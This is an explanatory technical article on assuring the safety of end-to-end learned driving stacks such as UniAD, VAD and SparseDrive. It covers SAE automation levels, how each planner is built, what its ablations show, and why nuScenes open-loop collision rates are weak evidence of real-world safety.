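# Safety assurance of end-to-end learned driving: from UniAD and SparseDrive to driverless operation

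## What an end-to-end driving stack is, and what changes when the driver is removed

A driving stack is the software that turns data from a car's cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. For most of the history of automated driving, engineers built it in separate pieces. Many developers have since moved to end-to-end stacks, in which a single training process shapes every step from sensor data to the car's planned path. So far, most of these stacks have run with a person at the wheel who watches and corrects them. Safety assurance for driverless operation means finding out, and showing to others, whether a stack can drive safely without that person.

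### From separate modules to one trained system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design, the modular pipeline, which divides driving into a sequence of stages. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning generates a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

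When a car with a modular driving stack approaches a parked van with a pedestrian half hidden behind it, the perception module outputs a box labelled "pedestrian", with a position and a speed. The prediction module outputs a likely path for the pedestrian into the lane, and the planner slows the car. If the car fails to slow, engineers can inspect what each module passed to the next, find the one that went wrong and replace it without changing the others.

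This design also loses quality at the handovers between modules. Engineers tune a detector for its average precision over all kinds of objects and a planner for safety and comfort. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the modules may therefore not serve a common goal, and that errors can compound along the chain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the summaries passed down the chain discard information from the original sensor stream. For example, a bounding box doesn't record that a pedestrian is leaning forward with one foot already off the kerb.

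An end-to-end stack removes that bottleneck. Chen and colleagues define such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that take in raw sensor data and produce a plan, control actions, or both. "Differentiable" means that, for any error in the final plan, calculus gives the direction in which to change each adjustable number in the network to make the error smaller. Training can therefore use errors in the planned path to adjust even the layers that process the camera image.

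A stack trained this way can still have distinct internal parts, though some early ones had almost none. ALVINN, in 1988, was a simple neural network that turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering output. UniAD (2023), which with SparseDrive (2024) is the best-known open design, has recognisable components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and its designers organised them all around the final plan. Guan and colleagues call such systems end-to-end because training shapes or couples their structure through the planning objective, not because they are "structureless". Commercial designs may expose less of their structure. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced everything from camera input to vehicle actuation with one network in 2024.

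Intermediate outputs help anyone who has to judge safety, but they are weaker evidence than they look. In a modular pipeline, the planner works from the bounding box around a pedestrian, so the box shows an engineer what information the planner had. In an end-to-end stack, the parts pass each other learned features, which are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, and the box on the engineer's screen may play little part in planning. In principle, the network could draw a correct box around the pedestrian and still plan a path through it. The first version of the survey by Chen and colleagues listed "verifiability" among the advantages of the classical pipeline, along with interpretability and ease of debugging. The later version omits the word, but end-to-end stacks are still difficult to verify.

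### Learning from recorded driving

The learned planner, the part of the stack that outputs the car's intended path, gets its basic skill by imitating human drivers, which engineers call behaviour cloning. A fleet of cars records what the sensors picked up and what the driver did next. Training adjusts the network until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did. If s is a situation, a the human's action and π the network, training minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a), where ℓ measures the distance between the two actions. The network needs no written rule about vans, because given enough recordings of people slowing for half-hidden pedestrians, it should slow too. But the recordings cover only the situations that human drivers got into. Once the network's own small errors have put the car half a metre too close to the van, it has few examples of that situation to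 learn from, and the errors can compound. Chen and colleagues call the underlying problem covariate shift. They also describe causal confusion, in which the network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. For example, it might learn to brake for the brake lights ahead and never for the pedestrian. The events that matter most for safety are also rare in the data, and human responses to them may be inconsistent.

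Developers now commonly add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions, largely in simulation, and is rewarded for good outcomes. Nebot and Berrio Perez list larger safety margins, smoother driving and less need for human intervention among the rewards. They expect this stage to take a network from driving like a good human to driving more safely than one. So far this is more an expectation than a finding, and they concede that reward design and the realism of the simulation limit what the stage can achieve. They also mention that moments when a driver corrects the car serve as training data, which means the supervising driver both catches errors and marks them for the developer.

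### Levels 2, 3 and 4

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the vocabulary for dividing the work of driving between person and machine. It starts from the driving task, which is everything a person or machine must do in real time to operate a car in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

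The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions a manufacturer designs a driving system to work in. One of SAE's examples limits a vehicle to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its ODD. When a machine performs the fallback, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

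Three of the six SAE levels matter here.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System |

From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged and is called an automated driving system (ADS).

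On the street with the van, a Level 2 system steers and controls the speed. It may well detect the pedestrian, but it is not required to. SAE International states that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and that the driver supervises for this reason. If the network misses the pedestrian and the driver brakes, the arrangement has worked as its designers intended. A driver who is looking at a phone still has the role of driver, because SAE International assigns roles according to the design of the system, not what people actually do.

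At Level 3 the person may look away, so the system must detect the pedestrian and brake by itself. It cannot hand this task over in time, because a car at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in under two seconds, and the Level 3 design assumes that the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to intervene. The system issues these requests when something fails or when it reaches the edge of its ODD. If a camera fails just as the van comes into view, the system alerts the person and keeps driving past the van and the pedestrian with one camera fewer. The person does not have to watch the road but must be receptive to the alert, as people can hear a fire alarm without listening for it.

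At Level 4, when the same camera fails, nobody has to respond, and the only occupant may be asleep in the back. The car must deal with the pedestrian using its remaining sensors, detect that it can no longer drive normally, and choose a place to stop. Stopping in the lane beside the van may be acceptable, or the car may have to continue to a clear stretch of kerb. A Level 4 car may still prompt someone to take the wheel where its ODD ends. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes prompts to drive "in order to maintain safety" from prompts to drive "in order to reach your destination", and only the second kind can arise at Level 4. A system can still be Level 4 if remote staff only advise it, but if it depends even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is Level 3.

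None of these labels is a safety rating. SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels by design intent, that no set of tests can conclusively establish a level, and that the taxonomy sets no performance requirements. A car designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it, ready to intervene. The taxonomy also rules out fractional or qualified levels, but the industry uses "L2+" and "L2++" for supervised systems that handle nearly all of the driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that such a system can perform 100% of the driving task to the destination. Under SAE's definitions it is still Level 2, because the driver remains responsible for whatever it misses.

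Much of the industry is moving toward these supervised products. Carmakers are concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance, according to *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026). *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report from Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW are giving up Level 3 for now while robotaxis advance. Many developers will therefore probably need to justify a step straight from Level 2 to Level 4.

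### What leaves with the driver

The network itself does not have to change when the driver is removed. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, which began in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, used the same end-to-end architecture as the company's supervised product. But without a driver, the system becomes responsible for more duties, which go beyond detecting pedestrians.

At Level 2, the driver decides whether the street, light and weather suit the system, but a Level 4 system must detect the limits of its own ODD and refuse to operate outside them. The driver also notices when something is wrong with the car. In SAE International's example, a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull to the left. A Level 2 driver feels the pull and corrects it or switches the system off, whereas a Level 4 ADS must recognise the deviation, correct it and bring the car to a safe stop. Imitation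 may not teach any of this, because recordings of competent people driving working cars contain few examples of it.

A good safety record with drivers supervising, however long, also does not show that the system is safe without them, because the record measures the network and the driver together. Suppose a fleet of Level 2 cars has passed a million parked vans and hit nobody. The network may have braked for every pedestrian who stepped out, or it may have missed some and the drivers braked instead. The crash record is the same in both cases, but it would stay the same without drivers only in the first. Logs of driver interventions help somewhat, but when a driver brakes early, the logs can't show what the car would have done a second later. How much worse the system might do alone depends on how many errors its drivers were catching, and any reliability target for driverless operation has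 to take account of that number.

### What assurance means

Engineers use "assurance" to mean grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The phrase appears in the 2019 edition of a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard. In the current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the essential concepts are claims and the argument and evidence that support them.

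Assurance in this sense is different from performance. A stack might brake for every half-hidden pedestrian it will ever meet, but if its developer has tested that situation only ten times, there is little assurance that it will. More testing would improve the assurance without making the car any safer. The distinction matters because whoever decides whether to remove the driver can't see how the stack will perform and has to rely on the evidence.

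For an end-to-end stack, the work of building those grounds runs roughly as follows:

1. Understand how the learned planner arrives at a path.
2. Read its benchmark scores for what they measure. Guan and colleagues warn that the distance between a planned path and a recorded one is, on its own, limited evidence of safe driving.
3. Set a reliability target for driving with nobody there to catch errors.
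4. Find the ways in which the stack could cause harm.
5. Test it against them, in scenarios and in simulation.
6. Decide which monitors, backup hardware and remote staff will take over the driver's safety role.
7. Gather road data, supervised and then driverless, and work out how much they prove.
8. Assemble the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Chen (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applies to end-to-end driving a method that also writes the counterarguments, or "defeaters", into the case.
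9. Obtain approval. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires a safety case that covers the entire driving task.
10. Manage updates, since developers go on retraining the network after approval and someone has to decide how much of the case each new version reopens.

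## How the planners work, from UniAD to SparseDrive and their successors

A driving stack may produce intermediate outputs, such as boxes around cars, lines along lanes and forecast paths for other road users. How much these reveal about the car's own path depends on where in the network they are produced. In UniAD, they come from the same parts that feed the planner. Some later designs need them only during training, and a few don't use them at all.

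The planners in this section work mainly from camera images. Most of them output waypoints for a separate controller to follow. These are the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next three or four seconds.

### UniAD

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues built UniAD around a bird's-eye view (BEV) of the scene. A network extracts features from each camera image, and a component called BEVFormer projects them onto a BEV grid centred on the car. The grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, and reaches some 51 metres ahead, behind and to either side. Each cell holds 256 numbers that encode what the cameras captured there.

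The later stages read this grid through queries. A query is also a list of 256 numbers. In an operation called attention, the network compares the query with the contents of the grid and updates it with information from the cells that match best. After several rounds, one query may hold what the network has extracted about a parked van, and another what it has extracted about the pedestrian half hidden behind it. The stages run in this order:

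1. Tracking. A set of 900 queries searches the grid for objects, and a query that finds one follows it from frame to frame. UniAD drops an object only after its confidence score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so it can keep track of a pedestrian who disappears briefly behind the van. One extra query stands for the car itself.
2. Mapping. Another 300 queries pick out lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings, and one more marks the drivable area.
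3. Motion forecasting. The object queries exchange information with each other and with the map queries, and the network outputs six possible paths for every object over the next six seconds. The car's own query takes part in this exchange.
4. Occupancy prediction. The network forecasts which grid cells each object will cover, in half-second steps up to two seconds ahead.
5. Planning. The planner combines the car's own query with a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward), compares the result with the grid once more and outputs six waypoints, which cover three seconds.

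One step remains, and this one involves no learning. A numerical optimiser looks for the path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖₂ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

where τ̂ is the planner's original path and Oₜ is the predicted occupancy at time t. The first term keeps the new path close to the original. D adds a penalty for every occupied cell near the waypoint, and the penalty grows as the cell gets closer, so the second term pushes the path away from places where the network forecasts an object. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 5. If the forecast puts the pedestrian in the lane one second from now, the waypoint for that moment moves away from them. If the forecast leaves those cells empty, D is zero there and the path stays as it was. The occupancy forecast also ends a second earlier than the path does.

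UniAD is trained only partly end to end. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then all the tasks together for twenty. To save memory, they keep the image network fixed throughout, and in the second stage they also fix the component that builds the grid. Training on planning errors therefore adjusts only the components after the grid, and cannot correct the earlier layers if they blur the pedestrian into the edge of the van.

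Hu and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which tasks help planning, training versions with some parts missing and comparing the results. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They measured how far each planned path lay from the human driver's and how often following it would have caused a collision.

| Version | Average distance from human path | Average collision rate |
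|---|---|---|
| Planner with no other tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks side by side, with separate output branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus occupancy prediction | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Extra tasks improved planning only when the planner could use what the earlier stages had extracted. The version that trained the tasks side by side planned worse than the version with no other tasks. Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting brought the path closer to the human's, while most of the fall in collisions came with occupancy prediction. Part of that fall may be due to the final adjustment, which needs an occupancy forecast to run. In Hu and colleagues' separate ablation of the planner, the adjustment cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% and moved the path slightly further from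 the human's.

An assessor can inspect UniAD's tracked boxes, map, forecasts and planned path. Comparing the path before and after the adjustment is especially useful, because if the adjustment often has to move the path away from people, the learned planner is not avoiding them reliably by itself.

None of these outputs establishes what the planner used, because the planner also reads the grid directly. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the tracker misses two cars at a junction, a fast-approaching one in one frame and a stationary one in two frames, yet the planner's attention is strong at both places. They present this as a strength, since a planner in a modular pipeline would have no information about a car that the detector had missed. For an assessor, it also means that the list of boxes is an incomplete record of what may have shaped the path. The attention map doesn't complete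 that record, because it shows where the planner drew information from but not how that information changed the path.

The same supplement includes failures. In one scene, the tracker gets the size of a large trailer wrong as it fills the road. In another, on a dark and narrow street, the planner is over-cautious about an oncoming vehicle. Hu and colleagues write that all the modules perform worse in such unusual scenes. Every stage depends on the same grid, so a correct box and a sensible path are not independent evidence that the network has interpreted the scene correctly.

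### VAD

UniAD ran at 1.8 frames per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly eight metres between frames. Building the grid takes most of the computation, and UniAD's dense forecasts add more.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced those dense outputs with vectors. It represents each lane divider, road boundary or crossing as a line through 20 points, and each road user's future as several possible paths. Its planner draws information first from the queries for other road users and then from the map queries, and outputs a three-second path. Both sets of queries still read from the BEV grid.

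VAD also adds three penalties to the training objective. The first, a collision penalty, applies when the planned path comes too close to the forecast path of the nearest road user. The required margin is 1.5 metres to the side and 3 metres lengthwise, and the penalty is the shortfall in metres, so a path that passes one metre to the side of a pedestrian incurs a sideways penalty of 0.5. The second applies when the path comes within a metre of the road boundary, and the third when its direction departs from that of the nearest lane line.

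These penalties, which Jiang and colleagues call constraints, apply only during training. Nothing in VAD rejects a path that violates them while the car is driving. The penalties also depend on the network's own predictions. When calculating them, VAD leaves out objects with a confidence below 0.5 and uses only the most likely predicted path of each remaining object. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in a training example, a planned path through that pedestrian incurs no collision penalty.

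The ablations suggest that the penalties help somewhat. The collision rate was 0.28% without them and 0.22% with all three. The map mattered more for following the human's path. When the planner had no access to the map queries, the average distance from that path rose from 0.72 to 0.86 metres. A version with a dense map had a collision rate of 0.39%, against 0.26% for a comparable version with vectors. The standard model ran at 4.5 frames per second and a smaller one at 16.8, both on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

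Vectors make some checks easy. An assessor can compute the same three distances and angles from logged drives and count how often the final path breaks the margins. VAD also ties the planner more closely to its detections than UniAD does, because information about other road users reaches the planner through their queries. But the planner receives the queries themselves, not just the boxes the network decodes from them.

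Some things that matter for safety have no visible output. Jiang and colleagues list traffic lights, road signs and speed limits as future work for VAD. For their simulator tests, they added a branch that classifies traffic lights from a crop of the front camera image. Without that branch, VAD has no output that shows an assessor whether it detected a red light. UniAD's map also has no category for traffic lights.

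### SparseDrive

*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) removed the grid itself. It represents the scene as a list of instances, each a road user or a piece of the map. Each instance has a list of learned features and an explicit shape. The shape is a box with a position, size, heading and velocity for a road user, and a line through 20 points for a lane or boundary.

The network starts with 900 boxes in places where objects often appeared in the training data. It projects a few points from each box onto the camera images, samples the image features there and uses them to correct the box. It does this six times, and after the first round it also brings in instances from the previous frame. Map lines go through the same procedure, which is why Sun and colleagues call the design symmetric. The network needs no separate tracking mechanism, because an instance gets an identity number once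 its confidence passes 0.2 and keeps that number.

A grid covers all the ground around the car, whereas a sparse design samples the images only around its boxes and lines, so it may miss objects the detector has no category for. Guan and colleagues list small obstacles and unusual objects among the things that sparse representations may miss. SparseDrive partly addresses this by starting the car's own instance from a compressed version of the whole front camera image. Sun and colleagues chose this in part to cover obstacles that sparse perception can't detect. SparseDrive can therefore avoid a mattress in the lane without drawing a box around it. This is good for safety, but an assessor can't tell from the boxes whether the car responded to the mattress or slowed for another reason.

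UniAD forecasts what others will do before it plans. SparseDrive forecasts and plans in parallel: it treats the car as one more road user and works out all the paths together, so that the forecast for the pedestrian can take the car's movement into account. The result is six candidate paths for each of the three commands, and a selection procedure then picks one:

1. It keeps the six candidates that match the current command.
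2. It compares each candidate with the forecast paths of other road users and sets the score of any candidate that would collide to zero. Sun and colleagues call this collision-aware rescoring.
3. It outputs the candidate with the highest remaining score.

Suppose the highest-scoring candidate passes the van at full speed, and the next one slows down. If SparseDrive has detected the pedestrian and forecasts that they will step into the lane, the fast path's score drops to zero and the planner selects the slower one. If it has missed the pedestrian, or forecasts that they will stay on the kerb, the fast path keeps its score. If all six candidates are predicted to collide with something, they all score zero and can no longer be ranked by score, so an assessor should find out what the software does in that case.

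In the ablations, a version with a single candidate path had a collision rate of 0.25%, against 0.08% for the full design. The rate was 0.12% without rescoring and 0.10% when prediction and planning ran in sequence. Removing past frames caused the largest increase in average distance from the human's path, from 0.61 to 0.77 metres. Nine candidates did worse than six. The six-candidate design itself scored 0.08% in one comparison and 0.07% in another, so a gap of 0.02 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

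Sun and colleagues also tested UniAD's final adjustment, and their result contradicts that of Hu and colleagues. The adjustment raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%. When they added it to SparseDrive, that planner's rate rose from 0.12% to 0.30%. The results probably differ mainly because collisions were measured differently. The usual check works on half-metre cells and ignores changes in the car's heading, whereas Sun and colleagues tested whether the boxes of the car and the obstacle overlap. The adjustment moves waypoints without regard to the car's shape and angle, so it could well do better on the coarser check. Whatever the cause, a component meant to prevent collisions may increase them, so an assessor should ask for each such component to be tested by itself.

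The gain in speed is clearer. The small version of SparseDrive runs at 9.0 frames per second, compared with UniAD's 1.8, and trains in 20 hours, compared with 144. At 9.0 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about a metre and a half between frames. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sun and colleagues timed UniAD on A100 chips and SparseDrive on newer RTX 4090s, and the small version also uses low-resolution images. The larger version, which has the best planning scores, runs at 7.3 frames per second and trains in 30 hours. Unlike UniAD, SparseDrive freezes no part of the network in the second stage of training, so training on planning errors can adjust the image layers.

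What an assessor can see also depends on how the network is packaged. NVIDIA's *sparsedrive* (2025) is a version that developers can call over the internet. It returns labelled boxes, forecast paths, map elements, confidence scores and one planned path for the car. The listed outputs don't include the other candidates, so a user can't see whether the rescoring rejected the path the network had scored highest. NVIDIA has also quantised the network, so it stores and processes numbers at lower precision. The company describes the planned path as safe but publishes no test results for this version. Anyone relying on it would need new measurements, because Sun and colleagues' scores are for the original network.

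### Planners that choose among many paths

UniAD's design has changed little since 2023. Version 2.0 came out on 29 October 2025, and the release notes in OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* list a move to newer software libraries and support for two more datasets, with existing workflows intact, but no new planner. The trained network differs slightly from the original. The model card, OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)*, gives an average error of 0.79 metres for the best motion forecast, against 0.71 in the 2023 paper, and a collision rate of 0.29%, against 0.31%. Retraining the same design can change how it behaves, so evidence about one set of weights doesn't automatically apply to the next.

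Other groups have taken SparseDrive's idea of considering several candidate paths much further. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts these planners into two families. Some score a fixed list of paths, usually a few thousand, which developers obtain by grouping similar paths from recorded human driving. VADv2 learns from human drivers how probable each path is. Hydra-MDP learns both from human drivers and from a rule-based teacher, a program that grades each path on measures such as collisions and progress. Other planners generate new candidates for each scene. DiffusionDrive, for example, starts from noisy versions of typical paths and removes the noise in steps.

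SparseDriveV2, the latest version of SparseDrive, uses a very long fixed list of candidate paths. It splits each path into a shape and a speed profile, and can combine 1,024 shapes with 256 speed profiles to make 262,144 candidates, 32 times as many as the usual list of 8,192. Scoring them all would take too long, so the network first scores shapes and speed profiles separately. It narrows them to 128 shapes and 64 speed profiles, then to 20 of each, and scores only the remaining 400 combinations in detail. The argument for long lists comes from an experiment with Hydra-MDP, in which planning scores kept rising as the list grew from 1,024 to 16,384 paths, until the chip ran out of memory.

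A fixed list of paths helps safety assurance because an assessor can examine every path the planner could choose before the car moves. The assessor can check, for instance, whether the list contains a full emergency stop from 50 km/h, or a swerve combined with hard braking. Such manoeuvres are rare in recorded driving, so the list may have few of them. A path on the list can also be discarded too early. A sharp swerve may make sense only at low speed, and a network that scores shapes separately from speeds could discard it before scoring the two together. Planners that generate their candidates have no complete list to examine. Guan and colleagues warn that these planners can produce plausible but unsafe paths and that ranking the samples is hard.

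The original SparseDrive detects a collision by comparing two explicit paths, a calculation anyone can repeat. In the version of SparseDriveV2 for NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the network scores each candidate path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. These scores are learned estimates of the grades the rule-based teacher would give. During training, the teacher can compute its grades from the recorded scene. On the road there is no such record, so a high score for avoiding collisions is only a prediction by the same network that chose the path.

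The name SparseDriveV2 also covers two different systems. For NAVSIM, Sun and colleagues use three forward-facing cameras and train without detection or mapping objectives. For Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, they use six cameras, bring back detection, mapping and motion forecasting, and drop the rule-based teacher. An assessor could therefore inspect detection boxes only in the simulator version. That version also needs a controller, which steers toward a point on the path whose distance depends on the car's speed. Guan and colleagues note that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the planner, so a good drive is evidence about the planner and controller together.

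### Planners with few labelled outputs

Li and Cui (2025), in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a planner needs detection and mapping at all. Their network, SSR, builds a BEV grid and compresses it into 16 lists of numbers, or tokens, according to the current command. The planner uses only these tokens. SSR is trained without human labels for things like pedestrians and lanes. It learns to imitate the human driver and to predict what the grid will contain at the next moment if the car follows its plan. Training compares this prediction with the grid built from the next camera images.

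SSR runs at 19.6 frames per second on an RTX 3090. On nuScenes, its paths were closer to the human driver's than UniAD's were (0.75 against 1.03 metres) and had fewer collisions (0.15% against 0.31%). UniAD's ablation showed that extra tasks helped its planner, but SSR scored better without them, at least on this benchmark. Good planning scores are therefore no evidence that a network can recognise a pedestrian in a form that a person could check. An assessor can plot which parts of the grid each of SSR's 16 tokens draws on, but no token carries a label such as "pedestrian" or "kerb".

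PARA-Drive is somewhere in between. According to Li and Cui, it trains detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting in parallel with planning and switches them off when the car drives. An engineer may be able to switch them back on for a test, but the planner doesn't take the detection boxes as input, so the boxes would only show what the shared features contain.

Vision-language-action planners of 2025 and 2026 build on large models that process both images and text. They produce a path or a driving action, sometimes with an explanation in words. EMMA outputs its plan as text, and SimLingo trains a network to match its language to its actions. *ORION* (2025) uses a vision-language model to guide the action. By November 2026, work such as *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had turned to training such models further, starting from their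 failures.

A sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian behind the van" is easier to read than a list of boxes, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The model generates both the sentence and the path, and it can produce a correct sentence with a path that doesn't slow down. Guan and colleagues list this mismatch among the risks, along with delay, invented content and poor handling of exact distances. They recommend separate tests for language used only in training, language the model uses while driving, and language used only to explain. Of these, only language used while driving could have influenced a particular decision on the road.

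### What a correct box proves

Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, a task that improves the network during training and may then be dropped, from an auxiliary interface, an output that remains visible while the car drives. They want developers to report which is which. For a safety argument, it also matters whether the final path depends on the output. UniAD's adjustment and SparseDrive's rescoring do depend on explicit forecasts, so an error in those forecasts can directly change the path. The boxes on the screen are not guaranteed to affect the learned planner in this way.

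A planner may ignore a correct detection because it has learned a shortcut. Guan and colleagues point out that joint training may lead a network to rely too much on the car's own motion or on the route, and too little on the images. VAD's results suggest how large this effect could be. When Jiang and colleagues gave the planner the car's current motion as an extra input, the average distance from the human path fell from 0.72 to 0.37 metres, with the same cameras and detection tasks. A car moving at a steady speed usually keeps moving that way, so a network can score well on most recordings by planning for it to continue, but this fails when someone steps out in front of the car.

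Missing boxes are just as hard to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, tracking recall, the share of labelled objects that the tracker finds, was 0.467 for UniAD and 0.601 for the larger version of SparseDrive. Many of the missed objects may have been far away or irrelevant to the path, and the planner may have responded to some of the others through the grid or the front camera. Recall doesn't measure how many fell into each group, but it does show that the boxes are an incomplete record of what was on the road.

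A more direct check is to alter part of the network's internal state and see whether the planned path changes. An engineer could take a recorded scene in which the car appears to slow for a pedestrian, delete the pedestrian's query and run the planner again. If the car no longer slows in the new plan, the planner was using that detection. If it still slows, the information may have reached the planner by another route, or the car may have been slowing for something else. Erasing the pedestrian from the camera images as well would help to separate these explanations. The published ablations can't replace this test, because they remove a whole task from training and report an average over thousands of scenes, while an assessor needs to know why the car did or didn't slow in a particular scene.

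## What benchmark scores say about safety

UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive all became known through their scores on the same open-loop test, which uses recorded drives from nuScenes. The planner outputs a path and a program compares it with the recording, but no car follows it. Closed-loop tests let the planner drive, usually in a simulator, and often rank planners differently.

### The nuScenes test

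The test set has 150 drives of about 20 seconds each, roughly 50 minutes in all, with a labelled frame every half-second. At each frame, the planner receives the camera images and a command, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The program then calculates the L2 error, which is the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment, and the collision rate. To find the collision rate, it places a box the size of the car at each waypoint and checks whether the box overlaps another road user's recorded position.

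The distance between the planned and recorded trajectories measures how closely the planner imitates the human driver, not how safe its plan is. If the driver edged past a parked van and the planner waits behind it, the plan gets a large error, although waiting may be safer.

Sun and colleagues reported an average distance of 0.58 metres and a collision rate of 0.06% for SparseDrive-B, the larger version of their planner, compared with 0.72 metres and 0.21% for VAD, the previous best. Each figure averages the results for one, two and three seconds ahead. SparseDrive-B's collision rate rose from 0.01% at one second to 0.02% at two and 0.13% at three.

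Papers calculate these numbers in different ways, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) explains. UniAD's method takes the result at exactly one, two and three seconds. VAD's method averages the results at every half-second up to each of those times, which lowers the figures because the early waypoints are easier. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) gives results for the small version of SparseDrive under both methods.

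| Planner | UniAD's method | VAD's method |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m, 0.31% | 0.69 m, 0.12% |
| VAD | 1.22 m, 0.43% | 0.72 m, 0.22% |
| SparseDrive, small version | 1.01 m, 0.32% | 0.61 m, 0.08% |

Measured by UniAD's method, the small SparseDrive matches UniAD. The collision rates in the last column also aren't all measured the same way. SparseDrive's 0.08% comes from Sun and colleagues' own collision check, on which UniAD scores 0.61%, so it isn't comparable with UniAD's 0.31%.

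### From 0.06% to a crash rate

On a naive reading, a collision rate of 0.06% means that about one plan in 1,667 ends in a collision. Each plan covers three seconds, so the car would crash about once in every 5,000 seconds of driving, or every 1.4 hours.

The arithmetic is also wrong, because the collision rate can't be a share of plans. At one second, SparseDrive-B's 0.01% would amount to about half a plan in a test set of this size. The figure makes sense as a share of waypoints, with one colliding waypoint among the roughly 10,000 in the first second. On that reading, a rate of 0.13% over six waypoints per plan means 0.78 colliding waypoints per 100 plans. About 0.70 of them are in the last second. Each plan has two waypoints in that second, and both could collide, so between 0.35% and 0.78% of plans contain a collision. The naive conversion then gives a crash every 6 to 14 minutes.

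Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that the usual collision check, which uses half-metre cells, flags about 2% of the recorded human paths as collisions, although none of those cars hit anything. At three seconds per path, that rate would mean a crash every two and a half minutes.

Even with a better collision check, the benchmark's collision rate would not be a crash rate, because no car drives the plans being scored. The rate could be too high, because a real car makes a new plan several times a second and might correct the end of a bad one before reaching it. It could also be too low, because the test puts the car back on the human driver's path at every frame, however bad the last plan was. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*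 that errors therefore never accumulate.

Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the planner brakes hard for the pedestrian by the van, the car behind continues as recorded and may drive through the braking car's bounding box. If the planner cuts in front of another driver, that driver can't brake or swerve in response.

The test set is also small. A rate of 0.06% corresponds to between three and four of its 6,019 frames, or to three of the 5,119 frames that Li and colleagues count as having a complete three-second recording after them. Consecutive plans overlap, so these frames could all come from one difficult moment in one drive. Even three unrelated events would be compatible with a true rate between one-fifth and three times the measured rate.

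Most of the driving is also easy, with a command to go straight in 5,309 of the 6,019 frames. *Don't Shake the Wheel* reports that the small version of SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.40%, five times its overall rate, on a subset of 17 drives with turns.

### Planners that can't see the road

In 2023, two groups tested how well a planner could score on nuScenes without sensing its surroundings. Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP, a network of three small layers whose input is 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading in four past frames, its speed and acceleration, and the command. Its average distance was 0.29 metres and its collision rate was 0.19%. VAD, which used camera images as well as the car's motion, scored 0.37 metres and 0.14%. The difference in collision rate amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819.

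With only past positions as input, AD-MLP had an average distance of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35 and adding the command reduced it to 0.29. The command is "turn left" if the recording shows that the human driver moved more than two metres to the left in the following three seconds, so it gives the model information about what the driver did next.

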